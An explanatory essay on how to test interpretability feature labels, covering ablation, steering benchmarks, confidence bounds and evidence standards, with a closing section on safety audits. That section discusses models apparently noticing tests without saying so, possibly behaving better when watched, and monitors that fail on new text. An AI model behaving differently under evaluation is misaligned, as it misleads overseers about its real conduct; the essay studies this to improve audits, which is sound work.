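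Features from a sparse autoencoder should be less prone to this problem, because the autoencoder isn't trained to find features that change the output. But a researcher who tries 131,000 features and reports the one with the largest effect is also selecting for effect, so the comparison with the whole activation is worth making in this case too.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network doesn't use a feature because removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases where other pathways compensate for the loss, which researchers call the hydra effect. For example, earlier researchers found that GPT-2 small has backup components that do a similar job to the ones that normally pick the name.

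Suppose a feature adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A backup component checks how much support the answer has received and makes up any shortfall below 3:

| What the researcher does | Feature | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Removes the feature | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes the backup | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the feature and holds the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

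In the unmodified network, the feature supplies the entire score, but someone who removed only the feature, and then only the backup, would conclude that neither mattered.

The last two rows give the same total but suggest different experiments. To remove both components, the researcher must know that the backup exists. Holding later components at their values from the original run doesn't require that knowledge, because it stops all of them from reacting. This measures the feature's direct effect but can miss a feature that works by changing what later components do, so researchers should report both the direct and the total effect.

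Other features in the dictionary can also compensate for the one removed. If separate features for Russian news and Russian fiction carry the same information as the general "Russian text" feature, removing the general one may have little effect, and the researcher would have to remove the whole group. Later layers might also recover the language from earlier words, unless the researcher removes the feature there too.

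A dormant pathway can thus make an unused direction appear important, as in the patching illusion, or make an important feature appear unused after an ablation. Researchers who claim that a feature is necessary should therefore state what they removed and what else could still react. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise argue that whether a feature is sufficient depends on the text and the kind of edit.

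### Steering a model without explaining it

If strengthening a feature makes a model write in Russian, the feature is useful for controlling the model's language. Some other mechanism may still determine the language when no one alters the feature, just as the grids in Ice Age caves may not have come from trance even though trance can make people see grids.

Steering with features isn't always the best way to control a model either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment that strengthened a group of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B to help it classify film reviews. With the worst of four prompts, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 45.3 to 82.5. With the best prompt, it rose only from 86.4 to 89.4. The best prompt without steering therefore worked better than the worst prompt with steering.

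*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares eight ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. It uses 70 open-ended questions, each in English and 31 other languages. The score combines the share of answers in the right language, $F$, with their relevance to the question, $R$:

$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

A model that always answered in Russian but was only 10% relevant would score 18 out of 100. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

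| Method | Overall score | Score for Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference in average activations | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Change language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 95.5 |
| Ask in English | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Ask in the target language | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Add a direction from a trained classifier | 48.6 | 82.5 |
| Add the difference in average autoencoder features | 42.3 | 67.6 |
| Use linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 56.8 |
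| Use principal component analysis | 15.1 | 16.7 |

In the best method, which was also one of the simplest, the researchers averaged the model's activations over text in each language, subtracted the source language's average from the target's, and added a multiple of the result while the model was writing. An equivalent method using autoencoder features scored half as much. The simple method did badly for some languages, such as Maltese, where it scored 15.6, compared with 68.7 for asking in English.

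The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 is large enough to matter to anyone choosing between these two procedures, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's dictionary is the cause. *CLaS-Bench* used the best layer it found for each method, which was layer 20 for the activations and layer 25 for the features. It could test the features at only five layers, because nobody had published autoencoders for the others. It also used a strength of 5 for both methods, but a step of 5 in the feature strengths need not produce a step of 5 in the activations, because the dictionary's directions overlap. Reconstruction damage, at least in its simple form, doesn't explain the gap, because the paper used the error-preserving edit.

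A little algebra suggests a cleaner comparison. Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between the averages for two languages. Since $h = b + Dz + e$,

$$D\,\Delta z = \Delta h - \Delta e$$

At the same layer, the direction from the features therefore differs from the direction from the activations only by the difference in average errors. If researchers applied both directions at that layer with steps of the same size, any difference in their effects would reflect information about language that the dictionary had missed.

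Even that comparison would provide little evidence about the labels. The method changes every feature whose average differs between the languages, regardless of its label, so the score of 67.6 for Russian does not test a feature labelled "Russian text". The simple method also requires researchers to know in advance what to look for, because they have to collect text in each language. A dictionary can suggest features that nobody thought to search for, but a benchmark of known languages does not measure this.

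### Controls for the edit itself

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the label. The null edit described earlier detects reconstruction damage, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several other controls.

If strengthening the "Russian text" feature makes a model write worse English, the cause might be the feature's connection to Russian or simply the size of the edit. An equally large edit in a random direction helps to separate the two, but it is a rather weak control, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will probably have little to do with anything the model uses. Editing another real feature by the same amount is a stricter comparison.

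Another control is to use values that occur naturally. If a feature ranges from 0 to 8 on real text, setting it to 50 shows how the model responds to a value that real text doesn't produce. Researchers can copy a value from a real Russian passage, or try a range of strengths and see where the effect begins. But a natural value can still produce an unnatural activation. In the two-coordinate example, the patch set $v$ to a value taken from a real input, and the result was (0, 1), which neither input produces.

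Researchers should also measure effects that should not occur if the label is correct. Removing a "Russian text" feature should have little effect on French or arithmetic. If it also worsens performance on Bulgarian, the label is probably too narrow, while worse performance on every language would suggest that the removal damaged the model generally. The feature may still have a real effect on Russian in either case, so these results count more against the label's precision than against the feature's importance.

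These controls don't all detect the same mistakes. A random edit of the same size would probably have less effect than an edit along the illusory direction in GPT-2, so the direction would pass that control. Patching the whole block and removing the disconnected part showed that it was illusory.

### How certain a measured effect is

Researchers often report the result of an intervention as a single number, such as the share of outputs that changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to attach a guarantee to that number. The researcher must first specify which inputs and interventions it describes. Suppose they randomly choose which parts of an explanation to swap between inputs. Swapping each part with probability 0.1 tests the explanation under mild changes, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under severe ones. A method that does well on one test could do badly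 on the other.

If each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the researcher fixes the number of independent tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The margin is about 14 percentage points with 100 tests and 4.3 points with 1,000, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 18,400. Suppose that one feature switches the model to Russian on 62 of 100 prompts and another does so on 55. These margins are much too wide to say which is better, although comparing the two features prompt by prompt might settle it with fewer tests.

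The formula doesn't allow the researcher to check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. For that, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version sets

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

and uses it in place of $\delta$ after $n$ tests. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of ever being wrong is still at most 5%. The price is a wider margin, about 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A more elaborate version takes account of how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a result.

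Researchers can also test more of the interventions they expect to fail, provided they reweight the results. Suppose 10% of the edits in the stated mix are large. Researchers who want more large edits could draw half their tests from the stated mix and use only large edits for the other half. Large edits then make up 55% of the tests instead of 10%, so each gets a weight of $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$. Small edits make up 45% instead of 90%, so each gets a weight of 2. The weighted average still estimates the effect for the stated mix.

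An interval shows how precisely someone has measured an effect, but not the route that produced it. More tests on GPT-2 would narrow the uncertainty around 46.7%, but the direction would be just as illusory. Asiaee measures how much of the original behaviour a patch restores and limits each score to between 0 and 1. This limit makes the guarantee possible, but it can also hide a warning sign. Wherever the whole activation already restores all of the behaviour, a learned direction that overshoots it would get the same top score.

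The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent, which fails if many of them reuse the same sentences. Tanyel and Ayvaz often test a pair of inputs in both directions, patching from the first into the second and then the reverse. They treat the two results as one unit when they calculate their intervals, so 100 such tests count as 50.

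## Standards of evidence for accepting a feature label

Researchers eventually have to decide whether to believe a label, publish it, or let others rely on it. Sharkey and colleagues complained in 2025 that interpretability researchers too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, partly because proper testing takes so much time and thought. Several groups have since proposed standards of evidence, which differ in what they require. Any of these standards, applied strictly, would leave many current labels in doubt.

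### Grading each claim separately

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and sorted the possible evidence into three grades. They grade each claim separately, so one paper can offer strong evidence that a feature helps to control a model but weak evidence about what the feature means.

| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
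| Its label is accurate | Selected passages that activate it | The label predicts activity and inactivity on unseen text | The label also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and does not fit similar features |
| It helps to predict or diagnose something | A correlation in the data used to find it | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | The predictions hold up on other kinds of data, and rival methods had the same labelled examples |
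| The model uses it | It is active at the right times, or behaviour changes in a poorly controlled experiment | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error, and researchers have tested other routes through the network |
| It can control the model | A few chosen successes | An improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Rival methods had the same chance to select and tune, and researchers measured robustness and side effects |

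Lamsiyah and colleagues apply the same distinctions to published findings. They accept one set of experiments on grammatical agreement as evidence of a mechanism, but only in the setting tested. They do not accept that features can be used to safely remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because the studies used different test questions and different checks on what the model should retain.

The grades have no numerical thresholds, so a label that predicts unseen text slightly better than guessing and one that is nearly always right could both count as moderately supported.

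Sharkey and colleagues describe a tougher test than any in the table, which is to build a working replacement from the explanation. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and others did this for curve detectors in an image network, replacing them with simple parts made by hand. Few feature labels are detailed enough for this test.

### A feature labelled "the text is legal advice"

Suppose a labelling model reads the 40 passages that most strongly activate a feature. All of them advise someone on an eviction, a dismissal or a disputed will, and the model labels the feature "the text is legal advice". The passages also share a formal tone, address the reader as "you", and contain words such as "tenant" and "liable". The feature could be responding to any of these.

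The researcher decides in advance that the feature should be active on at least 80% of the 200 passages that fit the label and at most 10% of the 200 that do not. The results are invented.

| Rival reading | Result (invented) | Wording the result allows |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 passages were unusual | Active on 92% of new legal advice and 1% of random text | "Tends to be active on legal advice like the examples" |
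| Formal tone | Active on 3% of formal letters about other matters and 86% of chatty legal advice | "Tends to be active on legal advice, formal or not" |
| Second-person address | Active on 5% of recipes addressed to "you" and 38% of legal advice about somebody else | "Tends to be active on legal advice addressed to the reader" |
| Particular words | Active on 7% of court judgments and 81% of legal advice in plain English | The same, adding "with or without legal terms" |
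| Any legal text addressed to the reader | Active on 64% of terms of service | "Often active on legal text addressed to the reader, including advice" |
| The label fits a neighbouring feature too | A model using the label picks the right feature 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50% | "One of several features" often active on such text |
| The pattern was in the text, not learned | At the same 1% rate on random text, the best feature in 20 randomised networks is active on only 55% of new legal advice | The same, adding "and training helped to produce it" |
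| The model does not use the feature | Removing it cuts the share of replies that recommend a lawyer from 78% to 31%, while removing an equally active feature cuts it to 75% | "Helps to make the model recommend a lawyer, on the prompts tested" |

Tone, address and vocabulary each fail to explain the feature on their own. A researcher who tested them only separately might have kept the original label, with a note about third-person advice. Terms of service are a better test because they combine legal vocabulary with "you" but give no advice. The feature is active on 64% of them, far above the 10% limit.

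The plain-English result is also uncertain, because it passed the 80% threshold by only two passages out of 200 and the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

The last row supports a claim about the model's behaviour, but not the claim that the model knows it is giving legal advice, because the model may recommend a lawyer whenever a conversation sounds as if somebody could be sued. Under Lamsiyah and colleagues' grades, this would be moderate evidence of a mechanism. Stronger evidence would require, among other things, a check that the effect came through a route the model normally uses.

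### Declaring the question before answering it

The verdict on the legal feature depends heavily on which passages the researcher chose to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this choice explicit. It asks researchers to declare the questions that an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation $e$ then has an average error

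$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(a(q),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the mix of questions, $a(q)$ is the network's real answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the gap between the two answers.

For the legal feature, each question is whether a particular passage activates it, and $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the mix contains equal numbers of recipes and pieces of legal advice, all addressed to the reader, the labels "legal advice" and "legal text addressed to the reader" make the same predictions, and both are wrong 6.5% of the time. If we add equal numbers of court judgments, terms of service and pieces of third-person legal advice, the feature stays the same but the wider mix distinguishes the labels, because "legal advice" is now wrong 29% of the time and "legal text addressed to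 the reader" 19%.

The remaining 19% is worth reporting too. If no short phrase does much better, the feature may not correspond to anything a short phrase can describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "residual risk" for the lowest error that any permitted explanation can reach. It also recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well, give the uncertainty, compare the result with explicit alternatives such as randomised networks, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

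Some of these checks take little compute. Researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. They also need few randomised networks, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ networks is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 networks.

These reporting rules would show when a label rests on one convenient kind of text. They would not stop someone from choosing that text, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes, but readers would know about the choice and could treat it as an assumption.

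### Thresholds fixed in advance

The 80% and 10% limits make it harder to justify keeping the legal label after seeing the results. Without them, the researcher might have accepted 64% on terms of service because such documents are "advice, in a sense".

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied the idea to a whole network and not to a single label. The network was tiny, with about 104,000 weights, and its task was to check whether brackets matched. McCann set four requirements for an explanation of it:

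- its predicted probabilities had to be almost identical to the network's, with an average difference below 0.0001 on a standard measure (KL divergence);
- its weights had to match the network's, with a mean squared error below 0.001 after lining up interchangeable parts;
- its predictions of what happens when someone patches single components had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects;
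- its predictions of what happens when someone removes single components had to meet the same standard.

These requirements are very strict, but three of them tested almost nothing in the main experiment. McCann built the explanation from the trained network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The original method predicted the effects of interventions badly, and in three of five networks its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements. McCann replaced it with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effects almost exactly. Only the requirement about probabilities was substantive, and the network missed it by a factor of 1.74.

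McCann reports all of this openly and describes the automatic passes as checks on the machinery. Still, the episode shows that fixing a threshold is not enough if the researcher can change the measurement afterwards. A registered plan for the legal feature would have to specify the passages, the cutoff for "active" and the scoring rule, as well as the 80% threshold.

The requirements were more useful when McCann applied the explanation of one network to others trained separately. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, which McCann traced to the networks performing the same computation with their internal directions rotated relative to one another. A common measure, the share of features whose dictionary directions closely match across networks, had hidden this rotation. The share was about 98%, so the networks would have passed a 90% threshold, even though an autoencoder trained on one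 network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess.

### What makes one explanation better than another

More than one label can meet the same standard of evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which two teams gave incompatible explanations of how a network performs the same algorithmic task. The paper takes criteria for choosing between explanations from several schools in the philosophy of science. An explanation of a mechanism must be falsifiable and must identify a chain of causes. Among explanations that meet these requirements, the most important virtues are simplicity, success with new observations, and being hard to vary.

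The physicist David Deutsch proposed the last of these. An explanation is easy to vary if someone can keep adjusting it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of explanation $E$. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

A researcher could use this to decide whether the legal label deserves an exception, such as "except terms of service for software". Suppose that the label gives its prediction for each passage a probability of 80%. Measured in bits, turning a wrong prediction into a right one is worth

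$$\log_2 0.8 - \log_2 0.2 = 2$$

If each extra word adds about 10 bits, an invented but reasonable figure, the six-word exception adds 60 bits and has to correct more than 30 passages to be worth including. A list of exceptions that each corrected one or two passages would lower the score. This result depends on the measure of complexity, though, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers have not agreed on one.

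Ayonrinde and Jaburi give sparse autoencoders a mixed assessment. Researchers often enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason, which looks like adjusting an explanation to fit the data. Some features also improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's output, so they act as spare parameters. They prefer compact proofs, in which a researcher turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee with a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

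These criteria would reject a label that holds up only after ad hoc changes, but they would not always be enough to decide between two good labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits remain in small networks even after researchers keep only those that are both accurate and minimal. In at least one example, two explanations are equally simple by symmetry.

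In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's. For example, a rule that recommends a lawyer whenever a question mentions a landlord might reproduce most of the model's replies to tenants. The rule would be behaviourally faithful on those questions even if the model worked in some other way.

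### Validating interpretations like medical treatments

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who interpret models of DNA should test their methods much as doctors test drugs. They had a language model extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, then checked 100 of its summaries by hand and found 98% agreement. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense, and most reported between one and three successes. Only 2.8% checked an interpretation with laboratory experiments.

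Zhou and her co-authors then ran their own test, using proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. Databases record many of the places where these proteins attach. The researchers trained models to predict attachment for five such proteins and used five methods to find which letters of the DNA had mattered to each prediction. They could compare the results with more than 88,000 sequences whose attachment sites were known.

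For a protein called CTCF, which has a long and distinctive site, all five methods did reasonably well in one of the models. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, they nearly always pointed to the wrong place. The methods also disagreed with one another: no two had an average rank correlation above 0.373, and even the most similar pair shared only about 13 of the 20 positions that each ranked highest. Every method sometimes succeeded, so anyone who wanted a convincing picture for a paper could still have found one.

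Zhou and colleagues propose three levels of effort. At the minimum, researchers should use three or more methods of different kinds, include negative controls, choose numerical measures before looking at the results, and report the whole distribution. With more computing time, they should also check that hiding the supposedly important letters worsens the prediction more than hiding random ones, and repeat the tests under varied conditions. Researchers who go on to laboratory experiments should pick targets at random from the whole range of scores, register them beforehand, and report every failure.

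The researcher should also stop before spending money on experiments if the methods strongly disagree or do little better than chance. This rule is sensible when experiments are expensive, but disagreement doesn't show that every method is wrong. The methods that did well on CTCF still produced very different patterns on the CTCF sequence that Zhou and colleagues illustrate. A strict stopping rule might discard a good method because the others were poor.

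Most of the proposal applies easily to feature labels. The researcher with the legal feature would report the 64% on terms of service as prominently as the 92% on new legal advice, much as drug researchers report side effects. The comparison with medicine is weaker in another respect, because a drug trial tests a treatment for a stated condition, while people may use a published label for purposes its author never considered.

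### Useful labels and true ones

Strict standards take a lot of work to meet. The comparisons in the legal example that measure activity use nine sets of 200 passages, or 1,800 in all. Doing the same for a dictionary of 131,000 features would take about 236 million passages, most of them written specially. Nobody is going to do this, and somebody who only wants to find an interesting feature doesn't need to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its reporting rules because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses.

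Some researchers go further and judge interpretations mainly by what they can do with them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to solving specific problems and measuring progress with experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now prioritizes safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

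A label can help researchers find useful neurons without being quite right. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using automatically written descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and their effects on the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. The descriptions clearly helped with the search, but the results don't show that each one was accurate.

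The comparison with trained classifiers is important in that study because a method can seem useful when something simpler would have done better. The legal feature might find 92% of legal advice, for example, and still be a poor choice if a search for "landlord", "court" and "contract" found 95%. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for an interpretability tool is that it be competitive with good alternatives on tasks that weren't chosen to favor it.

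Those who want stricter tests worry that exploratory labels lose their qualifications as people copy them into a database, then a diagram, then the introduction to another paper. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that something like this happened to one of the field's basic ideas, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers, including Cammarata himself, pointed to cases such as a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks they misread the evidence, and he blames weak tools and ordinary design problems in the early network they studied. He says that after standard improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

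Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his new readings of neurons need testing as much as the old ones did. If he is right about the history, a tentative interpretation shaped years of research, since sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to undo the supposed packing of features into shared neurons.

Rock art researchers have had a version of this argument. In the 1960s Tim Maggs and Patricia Vinnicombe began to record San paintings in South Africa in a standard form so that they could count subjects, colours and postures. Vinnicombe's counts in the Drakensberg mountains showed that the painters strongly favoured eland and seldom painted wildebeest, although wildebeest were common there. This is good evidence that they did not simply paint whatever animals they saw. The counts did not explain why eland mattered, so Vinnicombe turned to San testimony. David Lewis-Williams,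 who had also made counts early in his career, later argued that counting alone could not show what the paintings meant.

John Clegg, who described motifs as blobs with knobs, was more willing to leave meaning aside. His descriptions remain usable whichever interpretation is accepted, whereas a record that says "shaman" is of little use to someone who doubts that there were shamans. But description still involves interpretation, because somebody has to decide what to count. It also leaves the most interesting question, what the motifs meant, unanswered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same complaint in *Evaluating Explanations* about cataloguing a model's features, which they compare to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

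Vinnicombe's approach seems the best of these for feature labels. She kept her counts separate from her interpretation, so later researchers could accept one and dispute the other. A feature database could likewise store the test results beside each label, with the grade of evidence they support. People could then explore freely with weak labels, and anyone who used a label in a more serious argument would know how weak its evidence was.

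### Evidence in safety assessments

The amount of evidence a label needs should depend on how it will be used. Someone browsing a dictionary of features loses only a minute to a wrong label. A researcher who publishes a label needs at least tests on unseen text and close alternatives, because others will build on the label. A company that uses the feature to steer a product can tolerate an inaccurate label, but it has to measure the results and side effects of the steering.

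A label can also be used to accuse a model of bias. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which a certain neuron causes "the doctor" to be translated into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. In the data the researchers examined, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so these data can't show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing a gender by profession, which may be an unfair bias. If it represents "male", the model is just expressing the person's gender. To support the accusation, researchers would need to test the neuron on women who are doctors and men who are not.

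Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can be used to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They mention a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not generalize to ordinary web text. A safety monitor based on such a feature might do well in tests and then fail on documents that the model reads while it works.

Claims that a model did not do something are the hardest to support. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave no legal advice during a trial because the legal feature stayed inactive. In the invented results, the feature missed 62% of legal advice about somebody else, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the model gave no legal advice. An active feature can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the auditor can check it by reading the conversation.

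If a feature misses a share $p$ of the cases that matter, the chance that $n$ independent tests reveal no misses is $(1-p)^n$. For a miss rate of 1%, this falls below 5% only at about 300 tests:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

An auditor who wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% needs about 300 tests without a miss, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The tests also have to resemble the real cases. An auditor can collect enough realistic examples of legal advice, but nobody has 300 confirmed examples of a model secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

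Companies already use interpretability evidence in such assessments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used these autoencoders, which turn activations into English, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompts. They also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and automated investigators that used it did better than those using the alternatives.

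Changing a prompt and translating an activation into English are different methods, so they are unlikely to share the same weaknesses. Together they provide much stronger evidence than a plausible description. The correct answer is also known, because the model was deliberately trained to have the problem. But finding a planted problem does not show how often the tool would miss one that arose on its own during training.

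According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to something the model chose to do.

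The claim that a model behaves differently because it noticed a test needs more support than the claim that it noticed the test. If only a judge's reading of the evidence supports the causal claim, it would count as weak under Lamsiyah and colleagues' grades, and raising the grade would require a targeted intervention. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This omission matters because the audit will be too reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and could be too alarming if the model plays along with an obviously artificial scenario. Researchers could suppress the representation of being tested, rerun the same scenarios and report how often the model misbehaves, using an equally large edit to an unrelated feature as a control.

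Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on such evidence. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, including experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. If so, the assessment's behavioural results would deserve less weight, and more would depend on whether researchers can read the model's internal state correctly.

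Lindsey writes that investigations of incidents such as attacks on real computer systems often hinge on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator may have only one incident to study, which is not enough to calculate an error rate, so the rate has to come from the feature's record in other cases. The investigator can also rerun the model on the same text with the feature suppressed. If the label is "believes this is a simulation", the investigator should also test whether the feature is active when the model merely reads about simulations. Reporting that "a feature associated with simulated settings was active" would require much less evidence than reporting that "the model believed it was in a simulation".
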